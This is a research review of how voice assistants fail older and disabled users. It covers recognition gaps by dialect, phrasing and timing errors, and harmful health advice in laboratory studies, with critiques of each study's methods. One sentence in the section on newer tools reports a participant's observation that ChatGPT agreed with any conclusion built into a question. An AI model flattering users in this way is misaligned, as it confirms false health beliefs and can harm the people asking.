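People whose speech general recognisers often get wrong may do better with one trained on their own voice. According to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), Google's Project Euphonia showed that this can greatly reduce errors, and has since released a phone app for recording phrases and code for tuning an open model to the speaker. Someone still has to run the code, and making the recordings can be exhausting for a person with severe dysarthria. If the person's illness is progressive, the recordings may also go out of date as their speech changes.

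Limiting a recogniser to a few words can also make the task easier. Pucci, Piro and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing the integration of voice-based conversational AI and web augmentation*, used an Italian recogniser that about 170 people with speech disorders had helped to train. It chooses among 65 keywords, which are enough to navigate a web page but not to ask a health question, such as one about garlic and blood pressure pills.

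The five men with dysarthria who helped design that system were familiar with Alexa and Google Assistant and found them frustrating. All five described themselves as highly skilled with computers, and two had master's degrees in computer engineering, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their frustration.

Stammering causes a somewhat different problem, because each word may be clear once the speaker gets it out. Mills and colleagues describe a study in which 11 people who stammer kept diaries about using a Google Home for 22 days. They stammered more on longer phrases and when tired or stressed, and the device sometimes timed out before they had finished. A failed request can therefore make the next one harder if it adds to the speaker's stress.

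The effect of age alone is hard to separate from the effects of illness. The Parkinson's recordings are probably the best evidence here of how recognisers handle weak older voices, but most older people do not have Parkinson's. Cognitive decline may also matter, as an earlier experiment found that recognition was less accurate for speakers with Alzheimer's disease or age-related cognitive decline.

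### Accent and dialect

Recognisers also make more errors with some healthy speakers than with others. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the excerpts by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems showed a large gap. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

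The researchers looked for the cause of the gap in two parts of a recogniser. The language model predicts which words are likely to come next, and the acoustic model matches sounds to words. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, since the systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words that either group used. Grammar did not explain it either, at least overall. The companies' language models are not public, so the researchers used three similar ones, and the Black speakers' word sequences were slightly easier to predict with all three. The gap remained when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which points to the acoustic models, and so to a lack of Black speakers in the training recordings.

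Apple's system had the highest error rates for both groups. The researchers suggest this may be because it transcribed speech as it arrived, while the others seemed to wait for the whole excerpt. A voice assistant also has to respond quickly, so its error rate may be higher than that of the same company's transcription service.

The gap persists in health care. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and home-care patients. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking in nursing, all four systems, two from Amazon and two open ones, did significantly worse for Black patients. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, report that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered", and that some users change how they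 speak to be understood.

### Sixteen people and a Google Home

Recordings don't show what happens when a disabled person has to think of the command and say it at the right time. Masina, Orso and colleagues studied this in *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users* (2020) with 16 people from an Italian day centre. All had motor impairments with related language difficulties and needed daily help from a carer. Their conditions included congenital disorders, head injuries, brain tumours and neurodegenerative disease. Their average age was 38, and the oldest was 51.

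Participants sat in groups of four around a table in a laboratory furnished as a living room. A Google Home in the middle of the table controlled two lamps, a fan and a television. An experimenter demonstrated the commands and the correct word order, and everyone practised until they felt ready. The experimenter then asked each person in turn to carry out tasks such as changing a lamp's colour, playing a film or setting an alarm. Anyone who failed could try again as often as they liked.

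On average, 58.5% of attempts succeeded. The share of tasks people eventually completed was probably higher, because this figure counts attempts. The researchers used video of the sessions to sort the 182 errors into four types.

| Type of error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | 75 | 41.2% | Saying "put the red the lamp" instead of "make the lamp red" |
| Timing | 74 | 40.7% | Giving the command before the device had replied to "Hey Google" |
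| Comprehension | 19 | 10.4% | Changing the lamp's colour after a request to turn it off |
| Pronunciation | 14 | 7.7% | Struggling with "Netflix" |

Phrasing and timing together account for 82% of the errors. A test like that of Ballati and colleagues cannot detect either kind, because the researcher chooses the wording in advance and plays the recording at the right moment. An assistant might therefore get an excellent score on recordings of a person who could not get it to turn on a lamp at home. Better speech recognition would not help that person much, because the assistant still could not use the command, even if it was transcribed accurately.

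Older adults without these disabilities have some of the same trouble. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of Smart Speakers in Behavioral Intervention Research*, the research team had to make sure participants phrased their requests suitably. *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being* also reports a learning curve in framing questions.

Unclear speech may matter more than these results suggest, because the participants' articulation was fairly good. Their average scores were between 3.1 and 3.3 on a scale where 3 means mild difficulty and 4 means normal. The four types also describe mistakes by the user, with no separate category for correct commands that the device misheard. People with severe dysarthria would face recognition errors as well as errors of phrasing and timing.

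The exact shares are also unreliable because a few people strongly affected them. One participant made 30 of the 74 timing errors, and one made 21 of the 75 phrasing errors, while another made no phrasing errors. A different group of 16 could easily have produced a different order.

The phrasing errors occurred partly because the assistants were from the older, command-based generation. A language model would easily interpret "put the red the lamp", so many of those 75 errors might not occur with Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. Better interpretation of words does not by itself prevent timing errors.

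### Predicting who will succeed

Masina and colleagues also tried to predict who could use the device. A neuropsychologist and a speech therapist assessed each participant without knowing how anyone had performed. Their assessments gave ten possible predictors: two cognitive tests, voice loudness, two ratings of speed and rhythm, and five ratings of articulation.

The researchers then fitted several linear regressions, which estimate how much the success rate rises with each predictor when the others stay the same. To choose among them, they used the Akaike information criterion:

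AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and *L* measures how well the model fits the data. A lower AIC is better. Adding a predictor always improves the fit at least slightly, so the 2*k* term penalises models with more predictors.

The model with the lowest AIC predicted success rates from people's scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the therapist's four-point rating of how well they could repeat sentences. The MMSE is a 30-point test of general cognitive function, on which a score below 24 may indicate impairment. In this model, each extra MMSE point was associated with a success rate 3.7 percentage points higher, and each extra point for repetition with a rate 22 percentage points higher.

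Both predictors are plausible. People need memory and attention to produce a fixed command on time, and repeating a sentence closely resembles the task, since the experimenter had just shown them what to say. But the model is unreliable because, with ten candidate predictors and only 16 people, some combinations will fit well by chance, and selecting by AIC favours those combinations. The researchers then calculated significance on the same 16 people as if they had chosen the model beforehand, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

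The results show signs of this. The selected model had an AIC of 130.11 and a larger one had 130.69, a difference statisticians would normally consider negligible. Yet an MMSE point corresponded to 6.2 percentage points in the larger model and 3.7 in the selected one, and a repetition point corresponded to 31 and 22. Estimates that change this much when other predictors are removed are a poor basis for predicting how a new person will do.

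Masina and colleagues suggest that people with an MMSE score below 18 may succeed more than half the time if their speech is normal. Few participants, if any, can have scored that low, since the average was 26.1 with a standard deviation of 2.9. The study's own equation gives a success rate of about 48% for someone who scores 18 and has perfect repetition. A test score is therefore not a good basis for a carer to decide whether someone can have a speaker. The carer would learn more by letting the person try one for an afternoon.

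The participants rated the device 9.4 out of 10 on average, and all said they would want one at home, even though about four in ten attempts had failed. They gave these ratings aloud, in a group, to the researchers who had just hosted them, which may have raised the scores. Still, a light that comes on at the third request is valuable to someone who would otherwise have to call a carer. One participant with a painful shoulder thought the device would help with opening doors, but was afraid of crashing "the Google program".

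People might not be so forgiving about health information. No task in the study involved a health question. The closest tasks were asking for the news and the weather forecast, which have standard wordings that an experimenter can demonstrate, unlike questions about someone's own symptoms or tablets. The user also may not be able to tell that a health question has gone wrong, as they could if a lamp failed to turn on.

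### Speaking too early, too late or too slowly

Some of Masina's participants gave the command before the Google Home had replied to the wake phrase. Others waited so long that they spoke over its message that it did not know how to help. Dim moving lights on top of the device showed that it was listening, but they were easy to miss. Masina and colleagues recommend a more obvious signal and adjustable timing. The longer listening periods that Google and Amazon now offer should help with follow-up requests, but people still have to start the conversation.

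Endpointing failures happen later, when a person pauses partway through a request and the device replies too soon. The person then has to start again, and someone with a poor memory may have forgotten what they wanted. In Masina's study, people mostly had an experimenter to remind them of the task, but at home they may have nobody to do this.

People with dementia pause more, use more fillers such as "umm" and restart more sentences. Addlesee and Eshghi note that these features are so characteristic that researchers have used them to detect dementia from speech alone. In research with a voice-controlled robot, people with Alzheimer's disease struggled with the timing it imposed.

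Addlesee and Eshghi propose clarifying questions, which help after the device has interrupted the speaker but do not prevent the interruption. A person with dementia still has to understand the question and remember the missing word. Their test material, 21,000 questions and almost 85,000 other sentences cut off partway, lacks the fillers and false starts of real speech.

To prevent the interruption, the device would have to analyse the words as well as the silence. "Set an alarm for" is plainly unfinished, and a device that detected this could wait longer. Requests that might already be complete would still be difficult. After "Can I take garlic", a pause could mean that the person has finished or is about to name a medicine that is dangerous to combine with it.

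### Whether using a speaker makes speech clearer

People also adapt to voice assistants by speaking more slowly or loudly, and a few researchers have asked whether this gives them useful practice.

Smith, Sumner and colleagues (2021), in *Smart speaker devices can improve speech intelligibility in adults with intellectual disability*, used a Welsh charity's plan to put Amazon and Google speakers in its supported housing to run a study. They recruited 48 adults with mild to moderate intellectual disability. The charity randomly assigned households rather than individuals to get a speaker straight away or after the study, because housemates would share the device. The final comparison had 21 people with a speaker and 22 without, and none of them were given exercises to do.

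The researchers recorded everyone saying five typical requests, such as "play some music", and a set of unrelated words, before and after a period of about 12 weeks. Students who did not know which participants had a speaker rated how easy the recordings were to understand on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings of the requests rose by 0.36 points in the group with speakers and 0.11 in the group without. For the unrelated words, the gains were 0.13 and 0.02.

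The direction of the result is encouraging, particularly because the improvement on unrelated words suggests that people had not just practised a few commands. But the extra gains are only a quarter and a ninth of a point on a seven-point scale. The raters could see the intended words on a screen, so the ratings reflect how clearly someone said a known phrase, not whether a stranger would have understood it. The statistical test also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the some 2,000 ratings come from only 43 people and the model did not allow for individuals improving at different rates regardless of the speaker.

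The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not record how much anyone used the device, and people who had it for longer did not improve more. Participants may have practised until Alexa understood them, or they may have talked more with staff and housemates about the new smart speaker. The result does not apply to those with the greatest difficulty, because the study excluded people whom the charity thought unable to learn to use the device.

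There has been little further research. Mills and colleagues found only five studies relevant to using ordinary voice assistants in speech therapy, and Smith's was the only controlled trial of whether speech improved. The others included a survey in which some people with Parkinson's disease reported a clearer or louder voice. Members of the Welsh team have since run a feasibility study of smart speakers with 11 families of children who have speech difficulties (Makin, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Smart speakers are an acceptable and feasible speech practice tool for children*).

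If smart speakers do help users' speech, it may be because users have to work to be understood. Smith and colleagues suggest that a device for speech practice should demand fairly clear speech, but not so clear that the user gives up. Someone asking about their medicine, however, needs a device that understands their usual speech.

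## People asking health questions under observation

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 members of the public put medical problems to voice assistants in a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston. Participants were aged 21 to 75, but their average age was 42 and almost a third were under 25, so this was not a study of older people. All were native English speakers, because the assistants had recognised very little of what non-native speakers said in a pilot. Most had hardly used a voice assistant, though 52 of the 54 scored well on a test of reading medical words.

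Each participant used Siri on an iPad, Alexa on an Echo Dot and Google Assistant on a Home Mini. With each assistant, they worked on two problems about medicines and one emergency, drawn from 13 that the researchers had written. In one, you want something for a headache, but you have asthma and a nut allergy and take a blood thinner. In another, a friend at dinner has trouble breathing and her face looks puffy. Participants read the problem and then handed it back, keeping only a card with the medical terms. They had five minutes to question the assistant in their own words, and then told the researcher what they would do. A physician and a pharmacist rated how much harm the risky actions could cause in the worst case.

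Participants gave up or ran out of time on 226 of the 394 tasks (57%). They named an action in the other 168, and 49 of those actions (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have been fatal. As shares of all tasks, the figures are 12% and 7%. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) later described the 29% as a share of queries, but it is a share of the named actions, and a typical task took five attempts.

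| Assistant | Tasks | Participant named an action | Action could cause harm | Action could be fatal | Harmful share of named actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 18% |

The 2018 paper concludes that Siri was the most likely to cause harm. Siri did have the highest rate of harm per task, at 21%, but mainly because it was the only assistant that usually gave people something to act on. A larger share of the actions people named was harmful after using Google Assistant than after using Siri, though the numbers are too small to tell whether the two differ. Alexa caused little harm because it gave people little to act on, even with popular medical add-ons installed.

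Siri's results also partly reflect participants' own reading, since they could open the web pages it listed. Participants trusted Siri most, giving it a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa. They liked having several websites to choose from, and Bickmore and colleagues noticed that this let people pick the answer closest to what they already assumed.

### From chest pain to a page about falls

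In one of the emergencies, an elderly man grabs his chest and collapses in front of your house. The right response is to call an ambulance and, if he is not breathing normally, start chest compressions.

One participant told Siri about seeing a man hold his chest and fall down. Siri transcribed the first four words correctly but turned the rest into "Watertown in old is Jensen found out", then offered web results for that. The participant then asked a simpler question, what to do if a guy falls down. Siri recognised every word and found pages about falls. After reading them, the participant planned to talk to the man, keep him still, press a clean rag on any bleeding and get down to his level. The plan did not include calling an ambulance, and the clinicians judged that following it could be fatal.

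It is natural to shorten a request after it fails, and Siri understood the second attempt. But the shorter question no longer mentioned the chest, which was the detail that mattered. Auditors who graded only the second exchange might well have counted it as a success, because the pages about falls matched the question Siri was given.

Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases and found four in which a failure led the person to drop information like this. In nine others, the person left something out from the start and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. Some people split the problem into separate queries. One participant, asked whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin (a brand of warfarin), got an accurate definition of each from Alexa. Alexa couldn't answer a third query, about ginseng and the American drug regulator. The participant decided that ginseng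 was probably safe, although it can interfere with warfarin.

The researchers blamed the user alone for 20 of the 44 cases, the assistant alone for 13 and both for 11. This seems hard on the users. In one of the 20, the assistant gave a correct answer that was too long to follow by ear. In many of the others, the user left out details that a pharmacist would have asked about, but the assistant answered without asking. Participants also had to remember the problem after handing back the written version, which would be even harder for someone with a poor memory. Since 24 of the 44 cases began with a complete and correct question, teaching people to phrase questions better would not have been enough.

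### Hard problems and old software

The 29% is not an estimate of how often ordinary health questions end in harm, because the researchers designed the problems to be risky. A good answer had to take several facts into account, and a bad one could hurt someone. Bickmore and colleagues admit that such problems were beyond the assistants of the time. They also rated the worst possible outcome, including harm from repeating an action over time.

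The study also lacked a comparison group that worked on the same problems with a search engine or without any help, so people may have made some of the harmful choices anyway. Many people take ibuprofen for a headache. Someone who really takes a blood thinner has probably heard a warning about ibuprofen from a pharmacist, but a participant playing that role has not.

On the other hand, a headache while on a blood thinner is not unusual, especially in later life. The participants also had a quiet room, a fast internet connection and better health literacy than many patients. The researchers' main defence is that so many people use these assistants that even very rare harms will occur, which is true but applies equally to web searches. The study is better evidence of how harm can happen than of its frequency.

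The other objection is that the assistants have changed since the 2018 study. In one session, a participant asked Siri how many drinks were all right while taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until ten. A language-model assistant would be very unlikely to make that mistake, and it could also consider the asthma, the allergy and the blood thinner together. But unless it asks, it cannot account for a medicine the user forgets to mention, and users can still misinterpret a correct answer, as four did in 2018.

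In the 2021 experiment, 32 adults, again with an average age of 42, read four questions about medicines to a simulated assistant operated by a researcher. The assistant first repeated each question, either correctly or garbled as Siri had garbled it. It then always gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful in the earlier study. Half the time, it added that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

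Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 trials (42%). This included 33 of the 64 trials with a correct repetition and 21 of the 64 with a garbled one. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, but its chi-squared statistic of 3.1 corresponds to 0.08 in the usual two-sided test, so the effect is plausible but not firmly established. If the effect is real, it matters more for the new assistants than for the old ones, because an assistant that has clearly understood the question avoids many of the errors seen in 2018 but makes the remaining bad advice more convincing.

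The disclaimer had a much clearer effect. Participants chose to contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with it and 4 of the 64 without. However, these were first encounters, and some participants expected to stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time. One said the warning added information and made the answer more confusing.

### Diabetes questions in Chicago and Detroit

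The questions people come up with on their own tend to be simpler than the Boston problems. For *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) collected 200 such questions from 30 Black older adults in lower-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Detroit. The study was open to people aged 50 to 89, and participants were 60 to 84. Twenty-five were women, 17 had a university degree and 17 had never used a smart speaker.

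Participants first kept a five-day diary of health questions they might ask a website or voice assistant, then discussed it in an interview. Finally, each had a one-to-one session with a Google Home. The researcher demonstrated the device, let the participant practise, and asked them to find out about a new medicine, the symptoms of high blood pressure and a diet for diabetes. Participants could then ask any other questions about their health.

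Participants made 12 or 13 queries each on average, ranging from 4 to 31, and some of these were for music, the weather or small talk. Of the 200 health queries, 39 were about managing a chronic illness, 39 about the doses, interactions or side effects of medicines, 35 about what an illness was or how to recognise it, 30 about diet, and 19 about acceptable readings for measures such as blood pressure. The scenarios clearly influenced which topics were most common, since they mentioned a medicine, high blood pressure and diabetes. But the researchers had based the scenarios on the diaries, so they did not simply invent the topics.

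The most common of three recurring problems was that the device did not wake up, which affected all but two of the 30 participants. People said "Google", "Hi Google" or "Hello Google" instead of "Hey Google". One man left out the "Hey" in 13 of his 14 queries. People usually responded by repeating the phrase, saying it louder or pronouncing "Google" more carefully, which does not help when the "Hey" is missing. Some eventually asked the researcher or reread the instructions.

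The device also cut people off. One woman asked, "I'm a borderline diabetic, is there any information on preventions for diabetes?" The Google Home stopped capturing her speech after "information" and gave her general information about glucose intolerance. The captured words form a complete question, so analysing them would not prevent this kind of cut-off. The answer was close enough to the subject that a listener might accept it without realising that the device had missed "preventions".

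Explaining the situation before making a request is normal in conversation, and a doctor would want to know that a patient is borderline diabetic. But a voice assistant may stop listening at any pause, so a request that comes last is the part most likely to be lost. Participants responded by planning their questions more carefully. According to Harrington and colleagues, this often made them pause and take longer, so the device could easily cut them off again.

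The third problem was that the assistant sometimes gave replies such as "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that." One participant got nowhere with "how do I find if I'm diabetic", but "what do I do if I'm diabetic" produced the early signs and symptoms she had wanted. Taken literally, the second question is about what to do after a diagnosis, so it is hard to learn from her success how to phrase other questions. A man who could not remember the name of his blood pressure medicine asked for some names and got none. When he asked for the blood pressure medicines on the market, he got a list of eight from a health website, though his own may not have been among them.

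A refusal also gives the user little idea of what to change. Bickmore and colleagues describe an experiment by Cho and Rader in which people used a Google Home to look for information. In 40% of its replies, the device said in some way that it could not help, which left people unsure what it had failed to understand. They made more follow-up attempts after replies that were related to the question but didn't answer it, because they could see how to adjust their wording.

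Some of Harrington's participants dropped a question after a failure and asked about something else. The study does not count how often this happened, so the rate cannot be compared with the 57% of tasks in Boston that ended without an action. Abandoned questions are easy to miss in a usage log because someone who gives up on a question about diabetes and asks for music appears to have made a successful request.

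Participants compared the effort of being understood to code-switching, which in linguistics means moving between languages or varieties of a language. For many Black Americans, it also means adjusting vocabulary, pronunciation and manner in settings where others expect standard English. Participants described flattening their tone of voice and avoiding contractions such as "gonna" and words such as "fixin", which belongs to African American Vernacular English. One said, "We do it all the time now, depending on who you are talking to". Another felt she would have to write her questions down first, and a third said that working out how to ask defeated the purpose.

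### Culture, age or inexperience

Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background was "actually more at play" than age in many of the breakdowns. Their argument is worth taking seriously because the participants had decades of practice at noticing when they were changing their speech for someone else's benefit, and speech recognisers make more errors with Black speakers. The device also often failed on questions that mentioned race, such as how many of those infected with the coronavirus were people of colour.

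But the study has no comparison group of white older adults or younger Black adults, so it cannot show whether age or culture mattered more. The breakdowns do not point clearly to culture. "Hi Google" fails in any accent, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier studies found the same difficulty among older adults generally. Pauses can cause a cut-off in any dialect, and the failed questions about diabetes and blood pressure were close to standard English. The researchers could have used the session recordings and the device's record of each query to count how often it misrecognized features of African American speech, but they give no such count. Because of the pandemic, nineteen participants took part by video call, which may have added delay or distortion if the device was picking up their speech through the call.

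*Exploring How Older Adults Use a Smart Speaker–Based Voice Assistant* (Kim, 2021) found much the same problems in another group, 18 residents of an assisted-living facility near New York who were introduced to an Amazon Echo. They were aged 74 to 91, and none had used a smart speaker before. They forgot the wake word or confused it with something similar, and one man began a question with "Alaska". When someone asked about the status of the new garbage collection and paused after the word "status", Alexa defined "status". Long requests sometimes made the device stop listening while people sat waiting for an answer. Kim does not report the residents' race, so they are not a proper control group, but breakdowns like those in Chicago and Detroit can happen without a difference in dialect.

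They don't seem to be limited to older adults either. In *OK Google, Let's Learn* (2023), Desai and Chin compared 26 younger and 25 older adults who learned about health topics from Health Buddy, a voice program the researchers built into commercial devices. Everyone tried three ways of learning: listening to a monologue, having a dialogue that built up the subject step by step, and making a conceptual diagram. The dialogue and the diagram helped the younger adults more, but the two groups learned equally well overall.

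In Desai and Chin's experiment, older adults' conversations were no less fluent than younger adults'. In both age groups, people who had more breakdowns tended to learn less, but the experiment did not vary the breakdowns, so it cannot show that they caused this. Breakdowns affected older adults' willingness to use the technology more than younger adults'. However, Desai and Chin's program guided its users, while Harrington's participants had to work out what to say by themselves.

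Inexperience therefore explains at least as much as age, and it could also explain many of the failures in Chicago and Detroit. To separate the effects of inexperience and culture, a study would need older and younger Black and white participants with similar experience of voice assistants to ask the same questions. Harrington's evidence is stronger on how participants experienced the failures. A white beginner who says "Hello Google" and gets no response may conclude that the device is fussy. Many of Harrington's participants had already assumed that voice technology was not made for them, and getting no response appeared to confirm this.

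### What people wanted to ask, and whether they believed the answers

Kim's study offers better evidence than Harrington's that older people want to ask about health, because nobody suggested the subject. The residents met in groups of three and could use cards with sample requests in seven categories, such as music, news, games and reminders, none of which was health. Yet 91 of their 234 interactions with Alexa (39%) were about health, ahead of music (28%) and directions (13%). They asked what to do for arthritis, which medicine to take for flu and what magnesium does for the body.

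After using the device for at least an hour and a half, however, residents most often said it was good for other people but not for them. They already had pillboxes and paper diaries, and some thought relying on a speaker would make them look frail. Kim did not grade Alexa's answers to the health questions, so it is unclear whether poor answers contributed to this view.

Some of the residents' objections came from misunderstandings. Many thought they would have to load the information into the device themselves, or that anyone who walked in could ask it for their bank balance. Several expected a monthly bill, which Kim also counts as a misperception. That worry looks more reasonable now that Amazon and Google charge some users of their newer assistants.

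Brewer and colleagues (2022) studied belief more directly. They surveyed 201 people aged 65 and over, then interviewed 35 using scenarios about flu, migraine and high blood pressure. People reworded their queries, as they did in Boston and Detroit. They tended to use a voice assistant to confirm what they already knew and did not trust its answers very much. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), summarising the findings in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, report that older adults preferred more traditional sources, such as medical professionals.

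Checking a health belief with a voice assistant is risky when the belief is wrong, because a vague or irrelevant answer may leave it in place. The participant who looked up ginseng heard nothing to suggest that it was safe with Coumadin, but heard no warning either, and decided that it was safe. A person who already knows that aspirin is risky with warfarin loses nothing if Alexa can't answer.

Distrust expressed in an interview also does not guarantee caution. In the 2021 experiment, people said they would follow harmful advice in 42% of trials, even though they had only just encountered the assistant. Those participants were younger than Brewer's, and they might not have followed the advice outside the laboratory. Still, it would be unwise to rely on older users' scepticism to protect them.

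Wardle and colleagues observed similar checking with newer tools in 2024, when they watched 27 people put health questions to Google, ChatGPT and Alexa while thinking aloud. Everyone asked whether St John's wort works for depression, and then asked about something that concerned them personally, such as whether to take statins. About half said they trusted an answer partly because it matched something they had seen or heard before. One participant had noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with any conclusion built into a question. If voice assistants built on language models do the same, a person who asks "Ginseng is fine with Coumadin, isn't it?" may be worse off than someone who was told "I don't know that one" in 2018.

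Alexa did poorly in that study, six years after the Boston tests. Seventeen of the 27 participants said they would not normally use it for questions like these, and 11 thought its sources were of low quality. The study took place before most customers could get Alexa+. Kaitiaki notes that investment in voice assistants had fallen behind investment in chatbots, which may be why Alexa had improved less than one would expect in six years. The study provides little evidence about older users, as only two participants were 75 or over and none were between 65 and 74.

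The participants could see where Alexa's answers came from because they were using its phone app or had it available. Most of the native English speakers ignored the spoken reply and read the text. *Understanding voice‐based information uncertainty* (2023), a later paper by Brewer, points out that people judge online information partly by how it looks, and that a voice gives them no visual clues. Without these clues, listeners may trust an answer too much or misinterpret it.

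The Boston participants who used Siri had a screen, which let them see every misrecognised word, choose among websites and notice some of the errors. They still named 27 potentially harmful actions. Someone who uses a speaker because they can no longer read a screen has to judge the answer by ear alone.

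## Smart speakers in older adults' homes

Home deployments show what people ask a voice assistant when no researcher is in the room. The most informative one on health questions is also among the smallest. For *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use* (2020), Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater placed an Amazon Echo Dot, a small speaker with no screen, in the homes of seven people for three weeks.

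Participants were aged 65 to 83. Six were women, six lived alone, and none had a degree. They all had home internet because it came with their cable television, but they used computers, smartphones and tablets less than once a day, if at all. To find something out, six would ask another person and four would use a phone book. A speaker could therefore make more difference to them than to someone who always has a smartphone at hand.

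In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, a researcher set up each speaker with a new Amazon account, demonstrated the main features and left a printed list of commands. The team interviewed participants every week and later downloaded Alexa's command logs. An automated system also phoned participants in the evenings to ask what they had used the device for. The team automated these calls so that people would feel less obliged to use Alexa to please a researcher. Participants answered an average of 16 of the 18 calls.

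### From 4,150 commands to 1,049

The logs held 4,150 commands, not counting those spoken during researchers' visits. Pradhan and colleagues analysed about a quarter of them.

| Log entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All commands | 4,150 |
| Removed: commands inside a game, chat or other add-on | 1,329 |
| Removed: "Alexa" and nothing else | 998 |
| Removed: entries Amazon had marked "text not available" or "unknown" | 437 |
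| Removed: transcripts too garbled to understand | 174 |
| Removed: "stop" | 163 |
| Analysed | 1,049 |

Leaving out the add-ons made the seven people easier to compare, because they had different ones installed. Most of the other exclusions leave failures out of the results. "Alexa" alone makes up 24% of the log and 35% of the commands that people gave outside an add-on. A person who says the wake word and then takes too long to think of the rest of the command may leave an entry like this. Four participants said the device had timed out on them this way, and one described having to "do the whole thing over" while worrying that it would shut off again.

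Cuadra, Bethune and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Voice-First Ambient Interfaces to Support Aging in Place*, found much the same in the logs of five people who lived alone with an Amazon Echo Show, a speaker with a screen. Of 4,657 entries, 37% were either the wake word alone or audio that Amazon had marked as not meant for Alexa. The share ranged from 22% for one person to 50% for two others. One of those two, a man the paper calls Travis, pronounced the name "Alexia". The researchers changed his wake word to "Echo", but his share of these entries did not fall significantly. These figures may understate the problem, since a device that fails to wake may log nothing.

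Repeated requests are also hard to interpret. In Pradhan's study, 157 of the 1,049 commands (15%) repeated or slightly reworded the one before. Some of these were surely retries after the speaker misunderstood, but the log lacked precise timestamps. A person who asked the time twice in a row may have been misunderstood or may have wanted to know again five minutes later.

### Fifty-nine health questions

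Finding information was the most common use of Alexa in Pradhan's study, at 35% of the 1,049 commands analysed, followed by small talk (14%) and music (13%). Of the 366 requests for information, 16.1% were about health, 13.1% about celebrities and politicians, and 10.9% about history. The health questions numbered about 59, or roughly three per person per week, and made up just under 6% of all commands.

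Six of the seven participants asked at least one health question. The paper does not give the number for each person, so one person could have asked most of them. The total could also be too high, because it includes repeats, or too low, because it leaves out any health question that Alexa transcribed too badly to identify. Speech recognisers have particular trouble with the names of medicines.

People asked about Parkinson's disease, rheumatoid arthritis, hepatitis and diabetes, and about the right range for blood pressure or white blood cells. They also asked about prednisone, Prozac and the pneumonia vaccine Prevnar 13. Some questions were about everyday complaints, such as a headache. Pradhan and colleagues list one man's question, "Alexa my foot hurts what can i use to make it better", among the complex requests Alexa did not understand.

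One woman used Alexa to check her doctor's advice on controlling diabetes without relying only on medicine. Alexa mentioned exercise and diet, as the doctor had, and she reasoned that if somebody else says the same thing, "it must be true". The advice was sound, so no harm came of it. She had also wanted to check Alexa's answers against her computer, but never did because the computer was too slow and needed repair.

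In Cuadra's study, Alexa read 82-year-old Gilda a Wikipedia passage saying there was no good medical evidence that the Feldenkrais method, a form of exercise therapy she taught, improves health. Gilda told Alexa that it had disappointed her and began to describe a book that she said proved otherwise, but Alexa interrupted with a definition of the word "book". Gilda judged Alexa by whether it agreed with what she already believed, as older adults in the interview studies also tended to do.

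Nobody knows how many of the 59 questions got a correct answer, or any answer. The logs contained Alexa's transcripts of what people said but not its replies, and participants could report wrong answers in interviews only if they had noticed them. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2026) avoided this problem by placing audio recorders beside the Echo Dots of 15 people aged 66 to 94. Each recorder started when the speaker's blue light came on and stopped ten seconds after the light went out, which captured the reply and the person's first reaction. They collected 2,552 exchanges in four weeks. A pharmacist could use recordings like these to grade answers to real questions, but would also need to know what medicines each person took.

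The evidence on why people asked is better. Two of Pradhan's participants liked being able to ask without embarrassment. One had grandchildren who lost patience when she forgot what they had told her and who said she needed an Alexa. Four participants said the device led them to ask questions they would otherwise not have pursued. These people would often have had no answer without Alexa, so judging it only against a pharmacist or a careful web search would be unfair.

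### Reminders and shopping lists

All seven participants expected reminders, alarms and timers to be useful, and at least three had some trouble with memory. But they set only 26 reminders in three weeks, 18 of them in the first week. The count may understate how much they relied on them, since a daily reminder to take a tablet needs only one command, but the interviews also suggest low use. Five of the seven did not consider reminders or alarms reliable.

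Some participants doubted the technology because it depended on electricity and an internet connection, and because they had to be near enough to hear it. One man would not put his "life in the hands of a machine" by relying on Alexa alone for important medicines. He said that for a job interview he would ask Alexa to set an alarm, but would also set other alarms and have friends and family call him.

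Others doubted themselves. One woman, whose short-term memory was getting worse, forgot to set a reminder to pay her rent. She liked the idea of letting her daughters or her doctor set reminders remotely, which seems more promising for someone in her position than anything she would have to start herself.

Shopping lists did better, with participants giving 12 commands about them in each of the first two weeks and 23 in the third. One woman had got into the habit of telling Alexa whenever she thought of an item, then copying out the list before she went to the shop. The difference makes sense, because forgetting a grocery item is much less serious than missing a dose of medication.

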